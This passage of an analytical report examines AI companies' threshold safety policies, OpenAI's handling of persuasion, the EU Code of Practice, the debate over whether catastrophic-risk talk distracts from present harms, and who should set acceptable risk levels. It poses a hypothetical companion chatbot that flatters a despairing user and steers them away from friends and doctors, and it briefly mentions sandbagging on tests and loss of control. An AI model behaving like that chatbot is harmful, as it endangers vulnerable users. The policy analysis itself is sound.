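### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, for example to swing an election. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it on the ground that the framework is for "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would deal with the rest by forbidding political campaigns and lobbyists to use its products, by investigating misuse, and through its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave.

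*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that it ignored context, because persuasion can be "existentially dangerous" to a child, to someone who knows little about AI, or to people in an authoritarian state. An anonymous safety researcher thought the decision was reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to measure before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a weapon. Research supports him on the ambiguity. A team from Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people who believed conspiracy theories to question them, but the same ability could presumably plant a false belief.

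Difficulty of measurement cannot fully explain why OpenAI left out persuasion, though it is a fair reason to keep a danger out of a scheme that depends on measurement. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the framework's second list, "research categories", which covers abilities that might contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously or has not studied enough. That list includes self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests.

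Manipulation returned a year later, in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU Code of Practice. The document covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of ability each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the older one remains the foundation of its own practice. OpenAI has been rewriting that older framework since August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite followed Astra's approach to a critical cyber threshold, which gives no reason to expect persuasion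 to return.

### A companion chatbot and a user in crisis

Radsch's example of a child suggests a harder test than election propaganda. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) begins with a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. Her teenage son had spent months in intensive conversation with one of these characters before he took his own life. She alleged that the platform's design had contributed to his worsening mental health.

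Character.AI is not among the twelve companies in METR's survey. For a fairer test of thresholds, suppose a companion chatbot runs on a new frontier model from OpenAI. Over several weeks, a lonely user tells it about their growing despair. It replies warmly, agrees with the user's bleakest conclusions, and encourages the user to confide in it instead of friends or a doctor. The user's condition gets much worse.

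Before OpenAI could set a threshold, it would have to accept this as a danger worth tracking, and its five tests make that unlikely. One death is far below the bar for severe harm, though a model that talks to hundreds of millions of people might conceivably contribute to thousands of grave injuries in total. The "net new" test is looser than it sounds, since a harm can pass if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Harm from a companion available to everyone at all hours might pass. It is less likely to meet the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A death is irremediable for the person and the family, but when harm accumulates over months, the company has time to change the model.

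Even if the danger passed all five tests, OpenAI would struggle to write a threshold for it, because there is no obvious level of capability at which the danger begins. A capability threshold marks what a model is able to do, but the harm to this user comes from how the model tends to behave. A more capable model might even reduce the danger by recognising the crisis sooner and responding better.

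Before release, OpenAI would therefore test for other risks, namely how much the model could contribute to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the automation of AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that reviews the results, could correctly conclude that the model was below every threshold and recommend no further action. If the model reached High in biology, the company would have to add safeguards against people seeking help with pathogens, but the conversations about despair would continue as before.

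Other policies would do little better. Anthropic's thresholds concern much larger disasters. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold comes closest. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts. But the expected harm must be "at severe scale", and the policy treats manipulation as a form of misuse, whereas nobody in the example is misusing the model. xAI's sycophancy test is relevant to a chatbot that agrees with everything, but in the version METR surveyed, xAI had attached no threshold to it.

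California's Senate Bill 53 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's framework but would not cover the case either. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in "a single incident". If sixty users came to harm, each in a separate conversation, they would exceed the 50-person threshold, but a court would have to stretch the word "incident" to cover them. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.

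### What else would catch it

Developers mention usage policies, their rules for customers, more often than any other instrument. Such a policy fits this example badly because the user has broken no rule. If another business had built the companion, OpenAI could cut off that business for violating OpenAI's terms, but would not have to. A usage policy binds customers by contract, but the developer can rewrite it.

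The Model Spec is more relevant because it concerns the model's own behaviour. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation, human agency and care. An AI companion that deepened someone's isolation would plainly go against these. However, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for but sets no failure rate at which the company would have to withhold a model.

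Developers also publish system cards, reports on how a model performed in safety tests. A card could show that a model responds badly to people in distress, and the publicity might push the company to fix it. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out to Goldman and Kahn that some companies had published such reports months late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

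The law can bind a company more firmly. Under product liability law, a court can order a manufacturer to pay for injuries from a defective product, and under consumer law, a regulator can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Courts and regulators usually act after someone has been hurt, and a family that sues has to link the product's design to one person's mental state. Some newer laws apply before anyone is hurt. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and allows injured users to sue.

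Outside such laws, companion chatbots don't fit neatly into existing regulatory categories. Eom and colleagues point out that they affect mental health without being classed as medical devices, and encourage dependence without being regulated as social media. Regulators often treat them as "general wellness apps", which receive little oversight. The EU AI Act was written mainly for systems that perform a task, so it is poorly suited to harm that builds up over months of conversation.

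Eom and colleagues also interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions. The users described unwanted sexual content, emotional dependence, and safety features that made them feel stigmatised rather than protected. They said they had little recourse when something went wrong, but they wanted neither a ban nor an absence of rules. All were adults from Reddit communities about AI companions, so the interviews cannot show how common these harms are and provide no direct evidence about children.

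The users understood many of the risks and carried on, managing them as best they could. This finding is awkward for trustworthiness lists, because the European experts' transparency requirement would have told users that they were talking to a machine, which they already knew. Other items on the list, such as human agency and the prevention of harm, fit the case better, and an honest assessment under them would find a serious problem with our chatbot. The lists that the ethics side prefers can therefore identify a harm that a threshold policy misses, but they do not oblige anyone to withdraw the product.

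### A sensible division of labour?

Companies reply that their threshold policies were not meant to address every harm. Anthropic says in its policy that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise complements the company's other responsibility practices. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

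There are good reasons for a threshold policy to leave present harms to other documents. A hospital's fire plan does not mention infections, and nobody concludes that the hospital ignores them. Engineers who protect a model's weights from foreign spies need different skills from psychologists who study how the model talks to lonely people. A single document that covered every harm would probably be less effective at preventing any of them than separate documents would be.

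But a hospital can defend leaving infections out of one plan only if it has another plan for them and follows it. OpenAI has promised not to release a model that reaches High in biology until its safeguards are sufficient, and it has a procedure for deciding when they are. For users in crisis, it offers values and monitoring. If OpenAI does divide the work this way, its firmest promises are about the risks covered by its capability thresholds.

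The law partly reverses this imbalance. A threshold policy is mostly a company's promise to itself, while an employer who discriminates with the help of a model can be held liable under decades-old anti-discrimination law. A threshold policy can reasonably leave out a harm that existing law already covers, as long as someone enforces that law. This argument is weakest for companion chatbots and other products that fall between existing legal categories.

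Threshold policies can also cover more than catastrophic abilities. xAI's policy makes a model's release depend on how it behaves. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. A developer could set a similar limit on how often a model responds dangerously to a simulated person in crisis, and delay release if the model exceeded it.

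The threshold failure rate would have to be chosen carefully. If a service had a million conversations a year with people in crisis, a failure rate of 1 in 20 would mean 50,000 dangerous responses, and even 1 in 10,000 would mean 100. Short tests would also miss the slow growth of dependence that Eom and colleagues describe. Developers face comparable design problems when they try to estimate from a written test whether a novice could make a virus.

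In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini object to how the field decides what counts as AI safety. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, they often speak and act as if safety meant catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

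The two philosophers ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, not just how people use the term, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, who counts as an expert and whom governments consult. They favour the broad concept because it reveals what the different kinds of work have in common and makes people judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits. They therefore argue that researchers on social harms should work more closely with those on catastrophic harms and have a voice in political debates about AI safety.

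The definition allows the field to set priorities, though a critic might say that a field devoted to every kind of harm has none. Someone who accepts the definition can spend most of a budget on pandemics if the expected harm is greater or the money would prevent more harm there. The definition only rules out ignoring a harm on the grounds that it is another department's responsibility.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are writing about a field of research, so their argument does not imply that each company must cover every harm in one policy. But it can be used to judge the tests a company uses to decide which harms its policy covers. OpenAI's severity test compares harms on their merits, by size. The requirement that a harm be new is harder to justify on those grounds, because a person whom a model drives deeper into crisis is no better off if someone could have done the same in 2021. A company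 can reasonably answer that it is responsible only for what its model adds, but a model can add a great deal to a harm that already existed.

### Small harms that add up

The division of labour described so far depends on present harms and catastrophes being different things. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the survey of 3,555 papers, disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes a decisive risk, in which a very powerful system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from an accumulative one, in which AI systems cause many smaller disruptions over the years. They spread manipulation, weaken computer security, extend surveillance, destabilise economies and erode rights. Society can survive each disruption, but together they weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

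The argument exposes a weakness in any policy that judges dangers one at a time. If a policy ignores every harm below a limit, AI systems can cause many separate harms that each fall below it but together far exceed it. With a limit of 1,000 deaths, for example, twenty unrelated harms that each killed 100 people would all pass, though together they would kill 2,000. In Kasirzadeh's argument, the harms also interact. People who no longer trust any source of information will respond worse to a cyberattack on the power grid, so the two harms together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

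Critics' complaint about superintelligence also applies to her scenario. Nobody has observed such a collapse or has a well-founded probability for it. Societies also repair themselves, so an account of accumulating damage needs a reason to expect repair to fall behind. The individual steps are easier to study than a future superintelligence because researchers can measure trust, fraud or surveillance now, but the claim that they would combine into a catastrophe remains a conjecture.

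If the conjecture is right, a safety researcher who cares only about catastrophe still has reason to care about bias and manipulation. That doesn't mean developers should add a threshold for each. The total harm depends on many companies and governments, and a single developer's tests of its own model cannot show how close a society is to collapse. Probably a public body would have to monitor that, since it would need a view of the whole. The harm to our chatbot's user is also reason enough to help that person, whether or not it is linked to the collapse of civilisation.

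### The dispute over the EU Code of Practice

European officials had to address this question in practice. The AI Act places special duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the European Commission to set out how developers can meet those duties, and they had to decide which risks every such developer must assess.

The March 2025 draft required developers to consider a short list of risks and made others optional, including large-scale discrimination and risks to fundamental rights. Civil society organisations protested. Goldman and Kahn reported in April that some members of the European Parliament also objected that the draft had changed testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to voluntary.

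The text of the Act gave the critics a strong argument. Its definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A code that helps companies comply with the Act should not leave out part of what the Act protects.

Defenders of the drafters' choice can cite the same definition, which limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models. Even a simple scoring formula can discriminate by rejecting loan applicants unfairly, and the harm depends heavily on who uses the formula and for what. The Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as credit and employment. On this view, adding discrimination to frontier developers' duties would duplicate those rules and distract from dangers that only the largest models create.

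This defence works for a bank's own scoring formula, but it is less convincing when thousands of businesses build on one model. If that model rates some job applicants lower than equally good ones because of their names, every recruitment tool built on it may have the same fault, and each business will see only a small share of the cases. The developer is then in the best position to find the problem. NVIDIA included discrimination at scale in its policy on frontier models.

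The final Code, published in July 2025, is a compromise that favours the drafters. According to the provisions in METR's survey, four "specified systemic risks" are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. Signatories must also follow a process to identify any further systemic risks from their models, and the types they have to consider include effects on fundamental rights and public health. They must define measurable tiers for any risk they identify, as they must for the other four, but each developer makes the first judgement about whether it has found such a risk.

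Our chatbot would probably not count as a case of harmful manipulation under the Code, where the term refers to the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code could still cover it by the second route if a developer concluded that its model endangered public health on a large scale.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets the Code, covers only the four compulsory risks. These include manipulation, which OpenAI had to restore a year after dropping persuasion from its own list. The summary includes no categories added under the Code's open-ended duty to look for risks to fundamental rights. This is only an early indication of how much that duty will add, since a fuller version of the framework may discuss other risks and other developers may have gone further.

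## Does attention to catastrophe reduce attention to present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from work on present harms. A company can leave those harms out of its threshold policy without drawing attention away from the people who work on them elsewhere.

The hypothesis can mean that people who hear about catastrophe worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs, that funders and researchers move money and time away from present harms, or that lawmakers pass rules against catastrophe instead of rules against discrimination or deception. Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others. For example, a legislature could drop a discrimination bill even as voters became more worried about discrimination.

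*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that talk of existential risk, which the paper defines as the risk of human extinction, distracts from present harms. According to this argument, such talk brings hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about systems that do not exist yet.

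The seven philosophers and social scientists find little support for any of these steps. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment than fear is, and it also explains the fear. They also deny that attention is a fixed quantity, since worry about one danger of a technology can make people look harder at its other dangers. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone concerned with bias might spend a budget on cleaning up training data, which may do nothing to prevent a system from escaping control. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

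### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 (February) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

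In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

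The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the scale shown. The figure in brackets is the *P* value, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. A low value means chance alone would seldom produce a result like this, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off.

| Judgement | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
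| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people think AI less capable of immediate harm, and in Study 1 they made people think it more capable of such harm. In Study 3, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read about the end of humanity.

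In Study 2, people who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.42 points lower for how much immediate harms would matter if they happened, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The corrected *P* value of 0.051 is just above the cut-off, but such a narrow miss does not make the result unimportant. A better reason for doubt is that the fall did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as Study 2's but not a small one. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each rated one immediate harm picked at random, whereas participants in Study 3 were all American and rated every harm on the list.

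Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more cautious than their title. Hoes was similarly cautious in the university's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

A study that exposes people to five headlines once cannot measure the effect of years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people say they are very worried about everything, whereas distraction matters most when people have to choose, for instance which petition to sign or which candidate to support. A longer exposure can have a larger effect on beliefs about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard, where the median estimate of existential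 risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the paper's conclusions are about existential risk, so they don't show whether concern about anything else fell.

Catastrophe also may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. They also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after the best-known warnings, and hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

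Trippenbach and colleagues are on the safety side and want the public to demand rules against catastrophe. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms because people respond to them. If other campaigners follow this advice, concern about catastrophe will bring present harms more publicity, though critics may not welcome campaigners who treat those harms as a means to another end.

### Money and research effort

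There is much less evidence about money. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and leans towards the safety side. Grunewald looked at what happened to organisations concerned with present harms after spring 2023, when the pause letter and a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by leading scientists and executives made existential risk prominent.

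Funding for organisations that work on present harms did not obviously fall. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

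These figures make an immediate collapse in funding very unlikely, but they don't rule out a slower effect. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the August 2023 grants may reflect earlier priorities. The organisations were also among the most prominent in their field, and a public quarrel about AI could have helped them while smaller groups lost support. Interest in every aspect of AI was rising, so funding for work on present harms could have grown, but by less than it otherwise would have.

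Grunewald's analysis of Google searches has a similar weakness. Search interest in most of the ethics researchers and organisations it covered was at least as high after the spring of 2023 as before. In a statistical model, when interest in existential risk rose, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League also rose and interest in copyright fell, but for most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumed that no hidden factor, such as a major product launch, affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald admits that this is false.

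Critics can point to the size of some donations to groups focused on existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, cites a 2024 press report that the Future of Life Institute had received over $600 million. That is several hundred times the Ford Foundation's latest grant to DAIR, and a gap of this size gives the existential-risk side far more capacity to hire staff and lobby governments. But the money was diverted from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work, and someone worried about extinction might have given to pandemic prevention instead.

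Publication data don't settle the question either. The two studies described earlier found that researchers in the two fields seldom work together, but that doesn't show that one field grows at the other's expense. A proper test would follow the same funders and researchers over several years and record what they stopped supporting or studying when they took up catastrophic risk. Without such a test, the claim that catastrophic risk draws money and effort away from present harms is neither proved nor refuted.

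Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. This is partly right, since moving money from work on bias to work on catastrophe is a distraction only if catastrophe deserves it less. But people who share a budget cannot wait for that agreement, and they need to know whether one programme is growing at the other's expense.

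### Lawmaking

US states are a better place to look for a trade-off between the two agendas, because their legislatures have considered both kinds of bill over the same few years. If there was a trade-off in California in 2024, it favoured action on present harms over action on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which concerned catastrophic risks from the largest models, objecting in part that it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. Swoboda and colleagues point out that he signed several bills against deepfakes and other false content at about the same time.

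California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency planning in several places, both laws require a published framework and set short deadlines for reporting safety incidents. In May 2026, Colorado repealed the best-known American law against discrimination by AI before it took effect.

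Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its replacement drops that duty, along with compulsory risk management programmes and impact assessments. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), a business must instead tell people when an automated tool will be involved in an important decision about them, such as a hiring or loan decision. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can also correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with authority to override the tool. These duties begin in January 2027.

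Colorado's reasons for weakening its rules against discrimination had little to do with catastrophic risk. The change came shortly after two large states adopted rules against catastrophe, much as the distraction hypothesis would predict, but opposition to regulation of any kind explains it better. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's account, attributes the repeal to fears of overregulation, as reflected in the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its own Act. Governor Jared Polis had asked legislators to reconsider the original law when he signed it, and a federal lawsuit added to the pressure.

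Connecticut comes closer to trading rules on present harms for rules on catastrophe. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports that the state had twice failed to pass a broad bill on the developers and users of AI. In 2026 it passed a narrower one that regulates developers of frontier models. However, the frontier rules did not contribute to the broad bill's earlier failures, and the new law also addresses present harms by covering chatbots and the safety of young people.

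New York seems to have pursued both agendas. Six months after the RAISE Act became law, the state Senate passed a bill against algorithmic discrimination that would require independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly. Other states have moved protections into industry-specific laws. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up*, another law firm's review, found that health care dominated the year's sessions and that new employment laws require audits and impose duties to prevent discrimination.

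Bill counts also suggest that present harms have kept most of legislators' attention. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on automated or high-risk decisions made up 11.7% of the total and bills on employment 9.6%, compared with 5.4% for AI safety and 2.9% for frontier models. In March 2026 the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, counted 188 bills on deepfakes alone. But these counts give every bill equal weight, and most bills never become law. One frontier bill that the largest companies oppose could take up more of a legislature's time than a dozen on deepfakes.

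State committees set up to study AI show a similar pattern. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared their reports with research papers on AI risk, mostly from the field of human-computer interaction. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and excessive reliance on AI in 27%. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals, a topic in 48% of the papers, so concern about that danger is very unlikely to have led the committees to neglect present harms.

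Surveys of local politicians offer only limited evidence on this question. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another of 504 in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter. The officials' expectations about surveillance, misinformation, bias and other effects did not change significantly between the surveys. Support for regulating AI rose, and support for bias audits in hiring held steady. One would expect these results if warnings of catastrophe had not displaced other concerns. But the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may also have affected the answers, and Hatz and colleagues did not measure how much the officials had heard about existential risk. Most of the officials also did not expect to make decisions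 about AI in the next few years.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once found the distraction argument persuasive, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about it. He thought events had not supported the argument, either for individuals' opinions or for rival coalitions' influence on policy. In his view, the two coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts, though reluctant to work together, beginning with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as safety.

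The hypothesis is more plausible where an agenda has a fixed number of places. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. But a biased model sold worldwide is also a global problem. The EU Code of Practice also had a short compulsory list, which did not include discrimination.

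After Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the charge remains open only for decisions of this kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The summit and the Code are consistent with that argument, but neither shows what would have happened without the concern about catastrophe, when the British government might not have held a summit at all.

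## Who writes the threshold policies, and what holds companies to them?

Public bodies hosted the British summit and commissioned the EU Code, but companies write the threshold policies themselves. Critics object that each company decides how much risk everyone else must bear and then judges whether it has kept its own promises. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other, because a regulator could set the risk limit but leave companies to check their own compliance, and an outside auditor could hold a company strictly to a limit that was far too lax.

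### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) bases its case against the companies on the history of nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of modern risk analysis who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power, separated estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, which is a scientific question. Whether a technology's benefits justify that risk depends on what people value, so in a democracy elected representatives and regulators decide it, with advice from the engineers. Starr regarded technical experts making that decision themselves as a sign of an autocratic society.

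A society's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it is willing to bear, and Starr observed that people do not settle it just by adding up the harm. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, but many people would think the first case worse, and no measurement can show whether they are right.

Once a society has chosen its tolerance, engineers can turn it into numbers. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. For the equipment that prevents accidents, engineers use safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it:

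| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and a relief valve has to open each time. A level 2 valve fails at most once in 100 demands, so the tank would burst at most about once in 1,000 years. If the public will accept only one burst in 100,000 years, the plant needs a level 4 valve. Everyone involved then knows the target, and an inspector can check whether the valve meets it.

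Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the companies' frameworks, which contain aims such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe" but do not define a catastrophe or specify how improbable it must be. They also object to how companies use the term "safety case". In established engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to show that the system meets a limit someone has already chosen. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind uses safety cases in its framework to produce the targets themselves, which merges the two jobs that Starr kept apart. They conclude that AI companies are now deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

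Some companies publish figures, but these don't set an acceptable probability of severe harm. OpenAI defines how large a severe harm is without saying what probability of it the company would accept. xAI sets a limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions, but this limits the probability of a bad answer, and nobody knows how many bad answers lead to a death.

The comparison with valves also has limits. Engineers can count how often a relief valve fails because it does only one thing, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and people who want a weapon will keep looking for a request that it does not refuse. Khlaaf and Myers West would agree that a single failure rate for such a model makes little sense, because they think engineers can assess safety only for a specific use in a specific setting. Most of their paper is about military and other safety-critical systems. Their argument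 is strongest there, since an engineer can define failure for a system that helps soldiers choose targets. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that might help an unknown attacker.

### Why companies measure ability instead

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, agrees that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on ability. A risk limit might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage rise by no more than a certain number of percentage points. But the paper finds such limits difficult to use in practice because nobody can yet estimate these chances reliably.

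If *n* groups try to make a biological weapon each year, and a model raises each group's chance of success from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the model adds *n* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) successes a year. Suppose a government will tolerate one additional success in 1,000 years. If two groups try every year, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. If one group tries every 50 years, the limit is 5 percentage points, a hundred times as high. Nobody knows *n*, and the trial of laboratory novices left the effect of AI on their success very uncertain.

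Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the latter when making decisions. Risk estimates could carry more weight as they improve. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, makes a similar case in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history, and their models may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

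This is a good reason for companies to measure abilities, but not for them to choose the level at which an ability becomes too dangerous. Every capability threshold implies a view about acceptable risk, even if nobody writes it down. In the example above, if a company allowed a 5-point rise, outsiders could not tell whether it was assuming that attempts are very rare or accepting more risk than the government would.

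Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies should publish their estimates even if they are guesses. The essay gives only its three authors' views, but it appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most worried about human extinction. Companies might object that critics would attack any number they published. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting such criticism is partly the purpose, since people can't correct an estimate they can't see.

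In the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, NASA's managers estimated the risk of catastrophic failure to be a thousand times lower than its working engineers did. A published estimate can therefore give false comfort. But because both groups gave figures, anyone who saw both could tell that something was wrong.

Few of the companies' defenders claim that companies alone should choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that defining them involves difficult choices between values, and calls for a wider discussion. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that industry cannot decide alone how much risk is tolerable, because different societies can bear different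 losses. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Khlaaf and Myers West found in 2025 that international efforts had still not produced an agreed risk tolerance. Companies are therefore setting thresholds that governments have not agreed on, which helps explain the arrangement but doesn't make it more democratic.

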